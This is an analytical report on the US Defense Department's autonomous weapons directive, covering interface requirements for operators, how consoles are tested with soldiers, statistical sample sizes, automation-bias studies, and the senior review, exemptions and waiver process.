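A narrower rule of use, such as a ban on automatic fire near civilian air routes, changes what the crew has to judge. If the weapon fires automatically only over empty sea, the screen may need less information about airliners. The potential harm is also smaller, which matters under the neighboring paragraph on "appropriate" interfaces and controls. But the crew still needs to know whether the weapon is free to fire.

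There is some reason to expect program offices to try training first. In its 2018 paper, the United States listed reliable engineering, training and clear interfaces as separate measures, but it also concluded from past accidents, including those with Patriot, that operator error is often the cause and that better training and adherence to procedures could prevent such mistakes. Training is also usually easier to change than a console already on a ship.

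Procedures can also change after the designers have finished. Tan's example is the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril that can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself. Anduril has marketed it as having an operator who supervises and can intervene, but according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, the operator must make the final decision to attack or abort. With that procedure, the operator needs a screen for examining one proposed target. If a commander dropped the procedure, the same operator might have to watch several drones and notice the one about to make a mistake, which would require a different display. The directive forbids commanders to use a weapon outside the exempt categories without specific approval, so such a change could trigger senior review unless the weapon stayed within an exemption.

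### Three weapons compared

The three weapons below are imaginary, but each resembles a real one. They show how much the information people need depends on what they decide and when.

| | Ship's last-ditch missile defense | Loitering munition searching an area | Drone with terminal guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category | Operator-supervised autonomous; exempt from senior review | Autonomous; needs senior review | Semi-autonomous; exempt from senior review |
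| Who judges | The captain or watch officer, then the console crew | The commander who authorizes the launch | The drone's operator |
| What they judge | Whether the gun may fire by itself now, and in which directions | Whether the weapon may attack anything that fits its target description, in that area and period | Whether one particular object is the right target |
| When | Before switching to automatic, with a few seconds for a veto afterwards | Before launch, and later only if recall is possible | Before fixing the target, and later only while the link holds |
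| What the interface must show | Current mode, permitted directions, friendly aircraft, the track that the gun will engage next | Search area, time limit, expected civilian traffic, known recognition errors, behavior without a link | The exact object the drone is tracking, the age of the picture, whether an abort command can still get through |

The ship's gun has to be fast because a missile flying at 300 meters per second covers three kilometers in ten seconds, too quickly for a sailor to study each one. Horowitz describes an operator switching on Phalanx's automatic function when too many missiles are coming in. Most of the human judgment goes into that decision, which depends on what else is in the air. If one of the ship's own helicopters is returning, the officer may wait or block fire in that direction.

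The crew can still use a stop button during those ten seconds, but to use it well they need to see which track the gun will engage next. If the display showed only "automatic", they could stop all fire, including fire at a real missile, but could not tell from it whether they should.

A searching munition, by contrast, may engage specific targets that the commander or operator did not know of when activating it, which the United States' *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) includes among the uses of autonomy. The commander therefore has to judge a target description, an area and a period in advance. The 2018 paper suggests making this manageable by either confining the weapon to an area that is itself a military objective, such as an enemy headquarters complex, or having it look for a signature that civilian objects generally lack, such as the emissions of a military radar.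 Even a reliable signature doesn't remove the need for judgment because, as Horowitz points out, the radar may be on top of a school or a hospital.

Visual recognition is harder, and the same weapon can be much riskier in one place than another. Suppose that its software mistakes one civilian vehicle in a thousand for a tank, and that the errors are independent. The chance of at least one such mistake is about 0.5 percent if the munition examines five civilian vehicles in a desert before it finds a real tank, and about 39 percent if it examines 500 on the roads around a town. A commander who sees only the search area on a map cannot know this risk, so the planning screen needs to show the expected traffic and the error rate, or at least a warning that combines them.

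The 2018 paper says that even an attack on an authorized target could be "unintended" if the facts change significantly after authorization, for example because the two sides agree on a cease-fire. This could happen at any point while a munition searches for six hours. A recall command would help, provided the screen shows whether the munition can still receive it. If the munition has no link, the commander can only reduce the risk by choosing a shorter search before launch.

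The drone with terminal guidance looks simpler because its operator picks out one vehicle on a video screen. The drone then steers itself over the last kilometer, which takes about 33 seconds at 30 meters per second, and continues even if jamming cuts the link. The operator needs to know that the drone has fixed on the intended vehicle and not the one parked next to it. A box around the vehicle may be enough if it marks what the guidance software is actually tracking and visibly moves when the software switches to another object.

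When the link fails, the last picture may stay on the screen. Unless the display marks it as old, the operator may believe that the road is still empty and that the abort button still works. Horowitz describes Ukrainian drones that can continue to a target after jamming, perhaps with a stored library of targets they are allowed to hit. The operator's judgment still covers the attack if the software uses the library only to keep tracking the chosen vehicle. But if the software is allowed to pick another vehicle from the library after losing the first, nobody has judged that vehicle individually, and the operator needs the searching munition's planning screen before launch.

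## Turning the clauses into requirements and testing them on operators

Knowing what a screen should show is not enough for an engineer to test whether it is "readily understandable". The requirement must also specify who will use the screen and for what task, with numbers for how quickly and how often they must get it right. The directive contains no such numbers, but it does make an official responsible for ensuring that someone sets them.

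### The requirements the directive calls for

That official is the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, who oversees the writing of "concrete, testable requirements" for the non-AI elements of these weapons. The Under Secretary also oversees minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, and metrics for developmental testing, which takes place while the design can still change. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees standards for operational testing, in which military users try the weapon under realistic conditions.

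No set of requirements written under this paragraph appears to be public, so a company starting work on a console has none to consult. Some may still exist. The directive requires the Under Secretary to oversee their formulation but not to publish them, and individual programs may keep their own in specifications that outsiders never see.

The nearest public document is the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), which comes from the Under Secretary's own office. It offers test teams methods and best practices but describes itself as "not a directive". The guidebook says that requirements for autonomous systems are often "subjective, untestable, or poorly defined", and that measures for teams of humans and autonomous systems are not yet comprehensive or mature. It excludes automated tasks in human-operated systems and decision aids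 that do not physically act. Much of the equipment around a semi-autonomous missile is therefore outside its scope, although the directive's interface clauses apply to that missile's console.

The guidebook illustrates the problem with a robot arm that must avoid objects while picking up a tool. Some engineers specify the behavior in so much detail that the requirements conflict, because the arm must not touch objects but must grasp the tool. Others delete everything that looks untestable and leave a statement too general for the designer to work out what the arm needs to do. The directive's phrase "readily understandable" is too general in the same way.

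The guidebook advises specifying what a system must achieve before how it does so, defining which decisions the machine will make, asking for the minimum capability needed, and writing down the assumed operating conditions. Testers should help with this from the beginning, as the Department's instruction on testing already calls for, but according to the guidebook they have often had little part in writing requirements.

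### What the human engineering standard adds

Military Standard 1472 is much more specific about interfaces. Its 2012 edition, the Department of Defense's *Design Criteria Standard, Human Engineering*, is 381 pages long. It requires that users have information about operating modes "at all times", either automatically or on request. Every input must produce a consistent response that the user can perceive. Fire control systems must respond within the time limits in a table, and when a response will take longer than one second, the user must get a message that the system is processing.

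An engineer could use these rules with little change, but they do not replace the directive's interface clauses. The standard allows status information on request, so it might permit a console that shows the mode only in a submenu, which falls short of the "transparent" feedback the directive requires.

A list of standards from the Department of Defense (2022) dates a newer edition to 2020. The contract makes the standard binding on a manufacturer. The government is supposed to tailor the standard to each system, and if it does not, the contractor proposes which parts should apply and asks for approval. According to DAU's *Human Systems Integration (HSI)*, a guidance page from the Department's acquisition university, systems engineers "should apply" the standard. The directive does not require its use.

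DoD Instruction 5000.95 covers human systems integration, which means planning a weapon around the people who will operate, maintain and support it. This includes how many people the weapon needs, how they will be trained and how their equipment is designed. The instruction binds the Department's own organizations independently of the directive, which does not cite it. But it governs how programs plan, and a program could follow it carefully without setting a maximum error rate for its console.

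### A constructed example: an anti-drone gun

The weapon in this example is imaginary, and its round numbers are there to make the arithmetic easy.

A gun protects a base from small drones by firing guided interceptors. Its radar detects a drone at 2,000 meters, closing at 50 meters per second, and the crew must stop it before it comes within 500 meters. That leaves 1,500 meters, which the drone covers in 30 seconds. The gun's software takes 8 of those seconds to classify the object, and the interceptor takes 7 to reach it. The operator has the remaining 15 seconds, while the drone flies from 1,600 meters to 850.

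If four drones arrive together and the operator handles them one at a time, the operator has 3.75 seconds for each. This assumes the software classifies all four at once. Classifying them one after another would take 32 seconds, and by then the drones would be too close.

The gun has two modes. In *approve* mode it fires only at drones the operator has approved. In *automatic* mode it fires at everything the software classifies as a hostile drone, unless the operator stops it. As with Aegis, whether it fires when the operator does nothing depends on the mode, which makes mode errors more likely. The automatic mode also makes it an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. Because it defends an occupied base against a rush of incoming drones, it would probably be exempt from senior review, so senior officials would not check its console before fielding.

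#### Understanding

The console uses part of the 3.75 seconds. If it needs a quarter of a second to draw a new classification and another quarter to register a command, the operator has 3.25 seconds left per drone, and a cautious engineer might allow 3. A first attempt at a requirement would be that a trained operator chooses the correct action within 3 seconds, in either mode.

The requirement still needs a success rate. If the operator has a 95 percent chance of handling each drone correctly and the outcomes are independent, the chance of handling all four correctly is about 81 percent, so nearly one raid in five would include a mistake. To reach 95 percent for the whole raid, the operator would need to be right about 98.7 percent of the time with each drone. It is simpler to set the rate for the whole raid and require the operator to deal correctly with all four drones within 15 seconds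 in at least 95 percent of raids.

The 15 seconds follow from the drone's speed, the distances and the performance of the equipment, so another engineer with the same data would get the same answer. The 95 percent, however, is a decision about how much failure to accept. The directive refers only to reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", so someone in the program office must choose the figure and defend it.

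#### Status

Every screen, including any that an alarm brings up, should show the current mode, and a mode change should appear within half a second. The operator also needs to see which drone the gun will engage next and how much time is left to stop the engagement. If the radar has not updated a drone's position for one second, the drone may have moved 50 meters, so the display should mark that position as old.

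An inspector can check all of this without an operator, but finding out whether operators take in the information requires testing them. The tester can blank the screen during a raid and ask the operator which mode the gun is in, which drone it will engage next, and what will happen if the operator does nothing. These questions roughly follow the three parts of situational awareness that the guidebook recommends measuring: perceiving the situation, comprehending it, and projecting what comes next.

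#### Activation and deactivation

The operator should be able to take a single action, from any screen, that stops the gun from firing within half a second. Switching to automatic mode should require a separate confirmation, so that nobody does it by accident.

In automatic mode, the operator may need 3 seconds to notice that the gun has chosen a friendly drone and to press stop. The console adds half a second, so the display has to announce each launch at least 3.5 seconds ahead. Four announcements in a row take 14 of the 15 available seconds, which leaves too little time for a fifth. An engineer who expects larger raids must either show several countdowns at once or accept that the operator can't examine every target. With the second choice, the commander exercises more of the judgment earlier, when deciding whether to allow automatic fire.

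An engineer who reasons forward from the clauses can miss requirements, which System-Theoretic Process Analysis helps to find. The analyst takes a command and asks what happens if the operator does not give it, gives it when it is wrong to do so, gives it too early, too late or out of order, or stops giving it too soon or too late. For example, if the operator lets go of the gun's stop button too soon, the gun might immediately start firing again. The engineer can then add a requirement that a stop remain in force until the operator deliberately reactivates the gun.

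The guidebook describes a team that used this method on an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network, after the mandatory safety and airworthiness reviews but before the test flights. The team found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes to the test procedures. In some cases, it was unclear how the human and the software should hand control to each other.

| Interface clause | Requirement for the imaginary gun | Example of a console that fails |
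|---|---|---|
| Readily understandable to trained operators | In at least 95 percent of raids, the operator handles all four drones correctly within 15 seconds, in either mode | The same symbol means "waiting for approval" in one mode and "about to fire" in the other, and operators confuse them |
| Transparent feedback on system status | Every screen shows the mode, the next target and the time left to stop; a new mode appears within 0.5 seconds; positions more than 1 second old carry a mark | The mode appears only in a submenu |
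| Clear procedures to activate and deactivate functions | One action stops fire from any screen within 0.5 seconds and holds until reactivation; automatic mode requires confirmation | The stop button disappears while an alarm is on the screen |

Each row rules out some consoles, but only because the program office added numbers that the directive does not contain. Another office could accept 10 percent of raids going wrong and still claim to follow the same three clauses.

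### Putting operators in front of the console

The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.89* (2020) requires developmental testing to include "actual operators" who perform complete scenarios in a controlled environment, partly to collect data on the interface before operational testing begins.

The most useful list of what to evaluate in operational testing is in *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which DOT&E issued in December 2024, partly under the authority of Directive 3000.09. The manual applies to autonomous systems and those that use AI. Testers must evaluate the usability of the interface, the instructions users receive, how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, and whether they can recognize unexpected behavior and react in time to prevent a bad outcome. These items make much of "readily understandable" testable, but the manual sets no pass mark for them. It also excludes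 generative AI and reinforcement learning, a way of training software by trial and error, until test procedures for them mature.

The guidebook recommends different tests for different human roles, and the gun needs two of them. In approve mode, testers should mainly check whether the screen communicates the software's recommendation well enough for the operator to make an informed decision. In automatic mode, they should check whether the system detects problems and alerts the operator, and whether the operator then responds effectively.

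For the gun, the testers would recruit soldiers from the kind of unit that will use it, exclude anyone who had helped design the console, and give the soldiers the ordinary training course. Each soldier would use a real console to respond to simulated raids. Some raids would consist of four hostile drones, while others would include a friendly drone or a bird that the software had misclassified. The mode would sometimes change between raids, for example because the previous crew had left the gun in automatic. If the mode never changed, the test would have little chance of producing a mode error, so a count of zero would not show that the console prevents such errors.

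The testers also need a record of the gun's true mode, what the screen showed at each moment, and every command the operator gave. Without it, they cannot tell whether an operator who let the gun fire at a friendly drone misread the mode, mistook the drone for an enemy, or pressed stop too late. These mistakes need different fixes. The guidebook reports that test equipment for autonomous systems often gives testers no clear view of the system's status, so testers, like operators, may not know what the system is doing.

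#### Workload, usability, trust and errors

Testers commonly supplement such records with questionnaires. Many measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index, on which people rate six aspects of a task, such as mental demand, time pressure and frustration. A common measure of usability is the System Usability Scale, which converts responses to ten statements into a score from 0 to 100. Both are inexpensive and allow comparisons between designs. A high workload score can also show that an operator who made no mistakes was close to making one.

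Survey results depend on which users testers survey and when. In DOT&E's *Survey Pre-Testing and Administration in OT&E* (2017), the director of operational testing at the time complained of routinely seeing test plans that did not state which users the testers would survey or under what conditions. The director warned that the analysis could become impossible without that information, and that saying a test will measure "operator workload" was not specific enough. For the gun, a workload rating taken after a quiet watch would describe a different job from one taken straight after a four-drone raid. DOT&E's website also lists a memorandum on human-system interaction dated September 2019.

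Trust is harder to interpret because more of it isn't always better. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a companion to the autonomy guidebook, lists "calibrated trust" among the things to test. Operators' trust is well calibrated if they rely on the software when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. If every operator reports high trust in the gun's classifier on a questionnaire, that could be good news or a warning, depending on how good the classifier is.

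Overall accuracy can hide the problem too. If the classifier is right about 95 objects in 100, an operator who approves every recommendation without looking will also be right 95 times, and will seem excellent. Testers therefore have to count separately how often operators accept wrong recommendations and how often they reject correct ones. To get enough wrong recommendations to count, testers have to plant some, but if they plant too many, operators who see a mistake every few minutes will probably become more suspicious than they would be in service.

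Errors and decision times are the best evidence of whether an interface meets the clauses, since the clauses' stated purpose is to let operators make informed decisions. But the guidebook expresses doubt that reaction time and accuracy can capture human performance when many systems interact, and it notes that current methods often rely on test cases built for a single use. The gun's test results would apply to its console, its training course and its kind of raid. They would be weak evidence of how the same soldiers would perform when controlling the gun together with a radar jammer and a second battery.

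### How many operators are enough

If 20 operators each face one raid in which a mode error is possible and none of them makes one, that is only weak evidence that such errors are rare. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent operators make no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that the result leaves reasonably possible is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 percent, which is about 14 percent for 20 operators. The tester can therefore say with 95 percent confidence only that fewer than about one operator in seven would make the mistake.

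| Independent operators, none making a mode error | Highest true error rate still compatible with the result, at 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|
| 20 | About 14 percent |
| 59 | About 5 percent |
| 299 | About 1 percent |

These numbers are hard to reach for a weapon that may have only a few dozen trained operators when testing begins. Having each operator face more raids helps, but less than the total number of raids suggests, because someone who misunderstands a symbol in the first raid will probably misunderstand it in the tenth. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of results by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of raids per person and *r* measures how similar one person's results are to each other. If 20 operators face 15 raids each and *r* is 0.2, the 300 results are worth about 79 independent ones. With no errors, they would support a claim that the error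 rate is below about 4 percent, rather than 1 percent. The tester can't estimate *r* from a test without errors, so has to use a value from elsewhere.

Requiring zero errors can also fail good designs. A console with a true mode error rate of 1 percent, well within a 5 percent limit, would have about a 45 percent chance of failing a test that required 59 operators to make no errors. A test with 181 operators, about three times as many, can allow up to four errors. Passing it still shows with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 5 percent, and the 1 percent console would pass about 96 percent of the time.

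A program that cannot find 181 operators, or even 59, should report the weaker conclusion that its test supports. If 20 operators make no mode errors in testing, officials deciding about fielding need to know that the mode error rate may still be as high as 14 percent. Smaller tests are still good at finding serious defects. If a symbol confuses 30 percent of operators, the chance that none of the 20 makes a mistake is less than one in a thousand.

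### What experiments show about operators

Experiments with other consoles cannot supply a pass mark for the gun, but they do suggest where a test should look for trouble.

*Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (Cummings and Guerlain, 2007) tested how workload affects operators. In the study, 42 US Navy personnel supervised 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles that largely flew themselves, and redirected them in flight to new targets. With 16 missiles, performance was significantly worse on three objective measures, and the operators' situational awareness also declined. Cummings and Guerlain proposed that performance starts to suffer once a person is busy more than about 70 percent of the time.

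Software has taken over more of this work since then, and a 70 percent limit for longer missions may not apply to a 15-second raid. The limit is still a useful check on the anti-drone gun. An operator who needs 3 seconds for each drone and gets 3.75 is busy 80 percent of the time. To keep the operator at 70 percent, the console would have to support a decision in about 2.6 seconds. The missile experiment also suggests that whether a display is "readily understandable" depends on the operator's load. Operators may follow the same symbols easily with eight missiles and lose track of them with sixteen, so the requirement has to state the load.

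Over-trust is a different problem because it can occur even when people understand the display. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) reports two experiments in which people decided from uncertain visual evidence whether targets were enemy combatants or civilians, and whether to kill them. A robot then gave its opinion. It disagreed at random, but participants reversed their identifications and their decisions to kill in most of the cases where it disagreed, which made their decisions substantially worse.

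The participants were not trained operators and no lives depended on their decisions, so trained soldiers might do better. They might also do worse, because their own service would have bought and approved the software. The finding suggests a gap in the clause on understanding. If the gun's screen shows the word "hostile" beside a drone, every operator will understand the label, but many may stop looking for signs that it is wrong. A console designer could show the camera image before the software's label, and a tester could compare how many planted errors operators catch with each arrangement.

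Training may not be a simple fix for this. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn gave about 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task in a national security setting, with advice from either a human or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Over-reliance appeared among those with a little knowledge and leveled off among those who knew the most.

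This pattern was found in members of the public and concerns general knowledge of AI, so it may not hold for gun crews trained on one weapon. If it does, a short course could move operators from distrust to over-reliance, and "trained operators" would include people who are worse at catching the software's mistakes than they were before the course. Testers should therefore measure reliance after the course crews will actually take, and preferably before it as well.

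### How a test can pass a bad console

Testing the wrong people can easily give a misleading result. An engineer who has worked on the gun for two years knows what each symbol means, and an experienced test operator has seen dozens of similar consoles. Either might read the mode in half a second, while a new crew member might need two seconds. Since the clause is about *trained* operators, the test plan should specify the length of the training course and the time since the operator last practiced. A soldier who passes the day after training may have forgotten the stop procedure three months later.

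A light workload hides slow displays. If the console takes 5 seconds to understand and the gun's operator has 15 seconds to deal with a single drone, the operator finishes with 10 to spare and the test report looks good. With four drones, the same operator needs 20 seconds and runs out of time during the third or fourth. Long quiet periods also matter. Raids may arrive every few minutes in a test, whereas a crew in service might watch an empty screen for weeks. People who expect a raid at any moment will notice a change of mode sooner than people at the end of a dull night.

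The test setting can also be too easy. Operators in a quiet room with a perfect radar picture don't have to deal with jamming, smoke, shouting or a friendly helicopter that appears in the wrong place. The guidebook acknowledges that methods for testing humans and machines together often assume people respond predictably. That assumption may not hold under stress, and the guidebook recommends varying stress, workload and fatigue. Simulation makes some of this possible at little risk, but it can't fully reproduce the fear of being hit. The directive requires realistic operational testing in any case.

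Finally, a program can mistakenly rely on a questionnaire instead of measuring operators' performance. Operators may like a clean screen that leaves out the mode, or give it a high usability score because nothing went wrong during their session. They can't report misreading the mode if they don't know they did. If 18 of 20 operators call the display "easy to understand" but six of them let the gun fire at a friendly drone, those errors are stronger evidence that the display fails the clause than the ratings are that it passes.

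Avoiding these errors takes specialists in human performance, soldiers, simulators and time. The Department has recently cut its testing staff, and the guidebook already describes a shortage of people who understand both testing and autonomy. A program short of these resources can still technically comply with the manual by evaluating each item on its list, because the manual doesn't specify how many operators must take part or how hard the raids must be.

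## Taking a weapon and its interface through senior review

Test results for a console reach the Department's top officials only if the weapon needs senior review, and the organization that wants the weapon is the first to judge whether it does. Under the 2023 directive, the secretaries of the military departments, the commander of Special Operations Command and the heads of the defense agencies must request approval for any weapon that needs it. They send the request to the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, marked for the director of the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office.

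A program manager who isn't sure whether a weapon needs review can ask the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, which the 2023 directive created. Horowitz, then the office's director, called the group "essentially a clearing house" for such questions, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*. But the group advises only on request. If a program office wrongly concludes that its weapon is exempt and never asks, the directive doesn't require anyone outside that office to check the conclusion.

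The Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment has to ensure that the Department's acquisition guidance requires programs to document why a weapon is exempt from senior review. According to the directive, programs "should" do this before formal development and again before fielding. An inspector could find the reasoning later, though perhaps only after crews have begun using the weapon.

### Which weapons are exempt

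The 2023 text exempts four kinds of weapon:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend occupied bases, or vehicles, ships and aircraft with people on board, against "time-critical or saturation attacks", meaning attacks that leave very little time or come in overwhelming numbers;
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels on operational deployment;
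- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, for example by jamming a radar.

The supervised weapons must select "materiel", meaning equipment, as targets. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, pointed out to Breaking Defense that enemy tanks are equipment but tend to have people inside. He also thought the exemption for uncrewed vehicles depended heavily on the word "defending". A robot dog that carries supplies could have an autonomous cannon to protect itself and could fight enemy tanks if it wandered near them, without anyone having sought senior approval. The text supports this reading because that exemption does not mention time-critical or saturation attacks.

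Breaking Defense also inferred from the wider exemption for weapons with remote operators that a weapon may still fire after a network failure leaves its operator unable to see what is happening or give orders. An evaluator could dispute that such a weapon is exempt. Operators of a supervised weapon must be able to stop it even after a failure, including one caused by a lost link, and a weapon that keeps firing when nobody can reach it hardly meets that condition. The directive does not settle whether the exemption applies in this case.

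Kahn (2023) explains in *Decoding the Defense Department’s Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* that adding autonomy to an existing weapon can also trigger a review, even if the military has used the original for years. A weapon that already has senior approval needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. The interface is not on that list, so a service could replace the whole console of an approved weapon and, if nothing else changed, would have to test the new console but not submit it to the top officials.

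### Two weapons on the flow chart

The directive's flow chart turns these rules into yes-or-no questions. A "yes" to any question below means the weapon needs no new senior review. The table applies the questions to the anti-drone gun and to an imaginary loitering munition that searches an area for tanks and has no radio link after launch.

| Question | Anti-drone gun | Tank-hunting munition |
|---|---|---|
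| Does an earlier senior approval cover it, or is it only for semi-autonomous use? | No. It is new, and its automatic mode is autonomous | No. It is new and selects its own targets |
| Is it an operator-supervised weapon against equipment that defends occupied bases or crewed platforms from time-critical or saturation attacks? | Yes. It protects a base from groups of fast drones, and the operator can stop it | No. It goes looking for targets, and nobody can stop it |
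| Is it an operator-supervised weapon against equipment that defends uncrewed vehicles or vessels? | No. It defends a base | No |
| Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment? | No. It fires interceptors | No. It carries a warhead |
| Result | Ordinary acquisition procedures | Senior review before formal development and before fielding |

The gun's exemption from senior review depends partly on its interface, because it counts as operator-supervised only if the operator can stop it in time. If the stop button disappears from the screen whenever an alarm appears, and alarms accompany every raid, the operator cannot stop the gun during a raid, and it arguably needs senior review. But the program office that designed the screen also fills in the flow chart, and it will probably answer based on how the stop button is supposed to work.

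The exemption also depends on how the service intends to use the gun. If the base commander wanted the automatic mode to fire at people approaching the fence, the gun would need senior approval for that use because the targets would no longer be equipment.

### Who signs, and who advises them

Before formal development, the munition needs approval from the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest-ranking officer in the US military. Before fielding, it again needs approval from the Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman, but the third approval comes from the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment. All three must approve each time. Otherwise, the flow chart ends in the instruction "Do not develop or field the system."

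The 2012 text gave both decisions to the same three people: the Under Secretary for Policy, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition, Technology and Logistics. The Department later split that last office in two, and the 2023 text assigned one of the new offices to each stage. This division is awkward for interfaces because the research official, who oversees the writing of concrete, testable requirements for these weapons, signs when the console may be only a sketch and not at the later stage, when a finished console can be compared with the requirements.

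The working group supports the officials at both stages, which provides some continuity. The Under Secretary for Policy appoints its chair. Its members represent the two other under secretaries, the general counsel, the chief AI officer, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation and several parts of the Joint Staff, including its lawyers. Kahn says its purpose is to make sure senior officials have the evidence to judge whether a system can be developed safely. The group can also help a program find and fix problems before a review.

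The Department of Defense reserves no seat on the senior review for a specialist in human engineering or for the Under Secretary for Personnel and Readiness, who oversees training policy. The representative from the operational testing office is the member most likely to have seen soldiers struggle with a console. That office may have less to contribute in future because its proposed budget for the coming year is two-thirds smaller, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

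### Where the interface enters

Officials must verify seven points before formal development, and the human-machine interface is not explicitly mentioned in any of them. They check that the design has the capabilities needed for appropriate human judgment, that the weapon will stay within limits on time and area, and that its design and planned use account for risks to people and things that are not targets. They also check the measures against failure, the plans for testing and for following the Department's AI principles, and a preliminary legal review.

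A reviewer could still bring up the console under several of these points. The one on human judgment refers to the "envisioned planning and employment processes", and for the tank-hunting munition those processes rely on the planning screen, so the reviewer could reasonably ask for a mock-up. But a program office that prepares its papers by following the list will find no item for describing the interface.

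Two of the seven points reviewed before fielding involve the interface. Paragraph 4.1.d.(1) concerns human judgment, and paragraph 4.1.d.(5) repeats the interface clauses. Because paragraph 4.1.d.(1) uses the word "demonstrated", a drawing or a promise to improve the screen later would not be enough.

The 2012 lists followed the same pattern. In 2023 the Department added points about AI and non-targets to the list for formal development, and could have added one about interfaces. The omission is defensible, because nobody can verify that trained operators readily understand a console before the console and the training exist. But testing presents the same problem, and the list handles it by requiring officials to verify that test plans are in place. A similar point could require a plan for the interface, including what information the weapon will send to it.

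### The cost of finding a fault late

Formal development begins fairly late in a weapon's design. For a major program, it starts at Milestone B, the decision to begin full engineering development. For other programs, it starts after the preliminary design review that ends the technology maturation phase. Much of the basic design, including the weapon's sensors and radio, may be settled by then. The fielding review comes later still, when the service may already have trained crews and bought the first weapons.

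The work needed to fix a fault discovered late depends on where the fault lies. If the munition's planning screen uses a confusing symbol for the search area, programmers can replace the symbol and testers can try the screen with a new group of operators. The fielding list helps a little with such faults because it requires officials to verify that the service can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behavior.

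Suppose instead that the munition has a radio that can only receive. The operator can send a recall command, but the screen can't show whether the munition is still in range to receive it. If operators discover this in testing, new software won't help, because the munition has no way to transmit the missing information. Engineers have to add a transmitter, which needs power and space and may reveal the munition's position to the enemy. If the service has already built 500 munitions and the change costs $4,000 for each, parts and labor come to $2 million, not counting repeat flight tests. Before formal development, the same correction might have required only one sentence in the specification and a more expensive radio.

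The three officials would then have to choose between delaying a nearly finished weapon and accepting a weaker remedy, such as a rule that operators assume every recall has failed after ten minutes. The rule might be sensible, but it would not give operators the missing status. With crews waiting and the money spent, the officials would be under more pressure to accept it than two years earlier.

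A good program would discover the problem before the fielding review, during developmental testing, which must include actual operators. The gap in the earlier list matters most when a program postpones those tests or uses them mainly to check how the munition flies.

Some weapons may be reviewed only before fielding. The directive says that a weapon the Department will develop and then field needs approval before each step, which suggests that a finished weapon bought from a company needs approval only before fielding. Officials would then check the interface only after the company had designed it for other customers.

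### What no senior reviewer checks

The interface clauses apply to the anti-drone gun even though it is exempt from senior review. So do the testing requirements, however the service acquires the weapon. But under ordinary acquisition rules, the service that wrote the requirement for the console, paid for the console and tested it also decides whether it is good enough.

Some of the most demanding consoles are exempt from senior review. The automatic modes of Aegis and Patriot fall within the exemption for defense against time-critical or saturation attacks, and their crews may have only seconds to notice a mistake. The speed of an attack is not by itself a reason to skip the review, which takes place years earlier. A better reason is that the military has used such weapons for decades and knows them well, but that reason is much weaker for a new gun with a new interface.

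Ordinary oversight may catch interface faults in exempt weapons, but the Department does not always follow its own rules. In October 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) reported a congressional watchdog's finding that military AI projects, including weapons, do not always adhere closely to the Department's AI guidelines. Although the finding does not concern consoles specifically, it weakens the assumption that a service will meet a general requirement when no outside official has to confirm it.

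Tests, exercises and experiments do not count as fielding, so soldiers can fire the tank-hunting munition on a training range for several years before the officials review its planning screen. Horowitz told reporters in 2023 that the directive does not cover science and technology work. Breaking Defense noted that even the most advanced autonomous programs were then at the science and technology stage, including the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft and the Navy's Sea Hunter and Overlord ships.

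Horowitz's remark is accurate for the senior review, but it seems too broad if it means that the interface clauses are irrelevant to experiments, because the directive applies to the design, development and testing of weapons. Exempting experiments from the review makes sense for a new interface, which engineers can improve only by letting people use it. However, an exercise can also put friendly troops in front of a live weapon whose display nobody outside the program has examined.

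The definition of fielding covers operational use whatever the acquisition method, including prototypes, so a service cannot avoid the review by calling a weapon a prototype. For example, if a unit takes 20 experimental munitions abroad for an exercise, they need approval before the local commander makes them available for real attacks, because that counts as fielding.

### The waiver for urgent military need

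The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive senior review "in cases of urgent military need", a phrase the directive does not define. The waiver in the 2023 directive covers Section 4, which contains both lists of points to verify, and paragraph 1.2.c, which requires the approvals. It does not cover paragraph 1.2.a.(3), which contains the interface clauses, or the services' separate duty to design interfaces that meet those clauses. The testing requirements in Section 3 also still apply.

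On paper, therefore, a weapon whose reviews are waived must meet the same interface requirements as a reviewed one. Suppose the Deputy Secretary waives both reviews for the tank-hunting munition during a war. Its planning screen must still be readily understandable, and the service must still test it. But the three officials no longer have to verify that the service has done so, and the service has a reason to shorten the tests because the weapon is needed urgently. The directive sets no expiry date for a waiver and does not require a review later, when there might be more time.

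The 2012 waiver was narrower because it did not cover the legal review, so top officials still had to ensure that lawyers had examined the weapon. The 2023 waiver has no such exception, though another paragraph still requires the services to conduct a legal review. As with the interface, the waiver removes the need for top officials to confirm that the duty has been met but leaves the duty in place.

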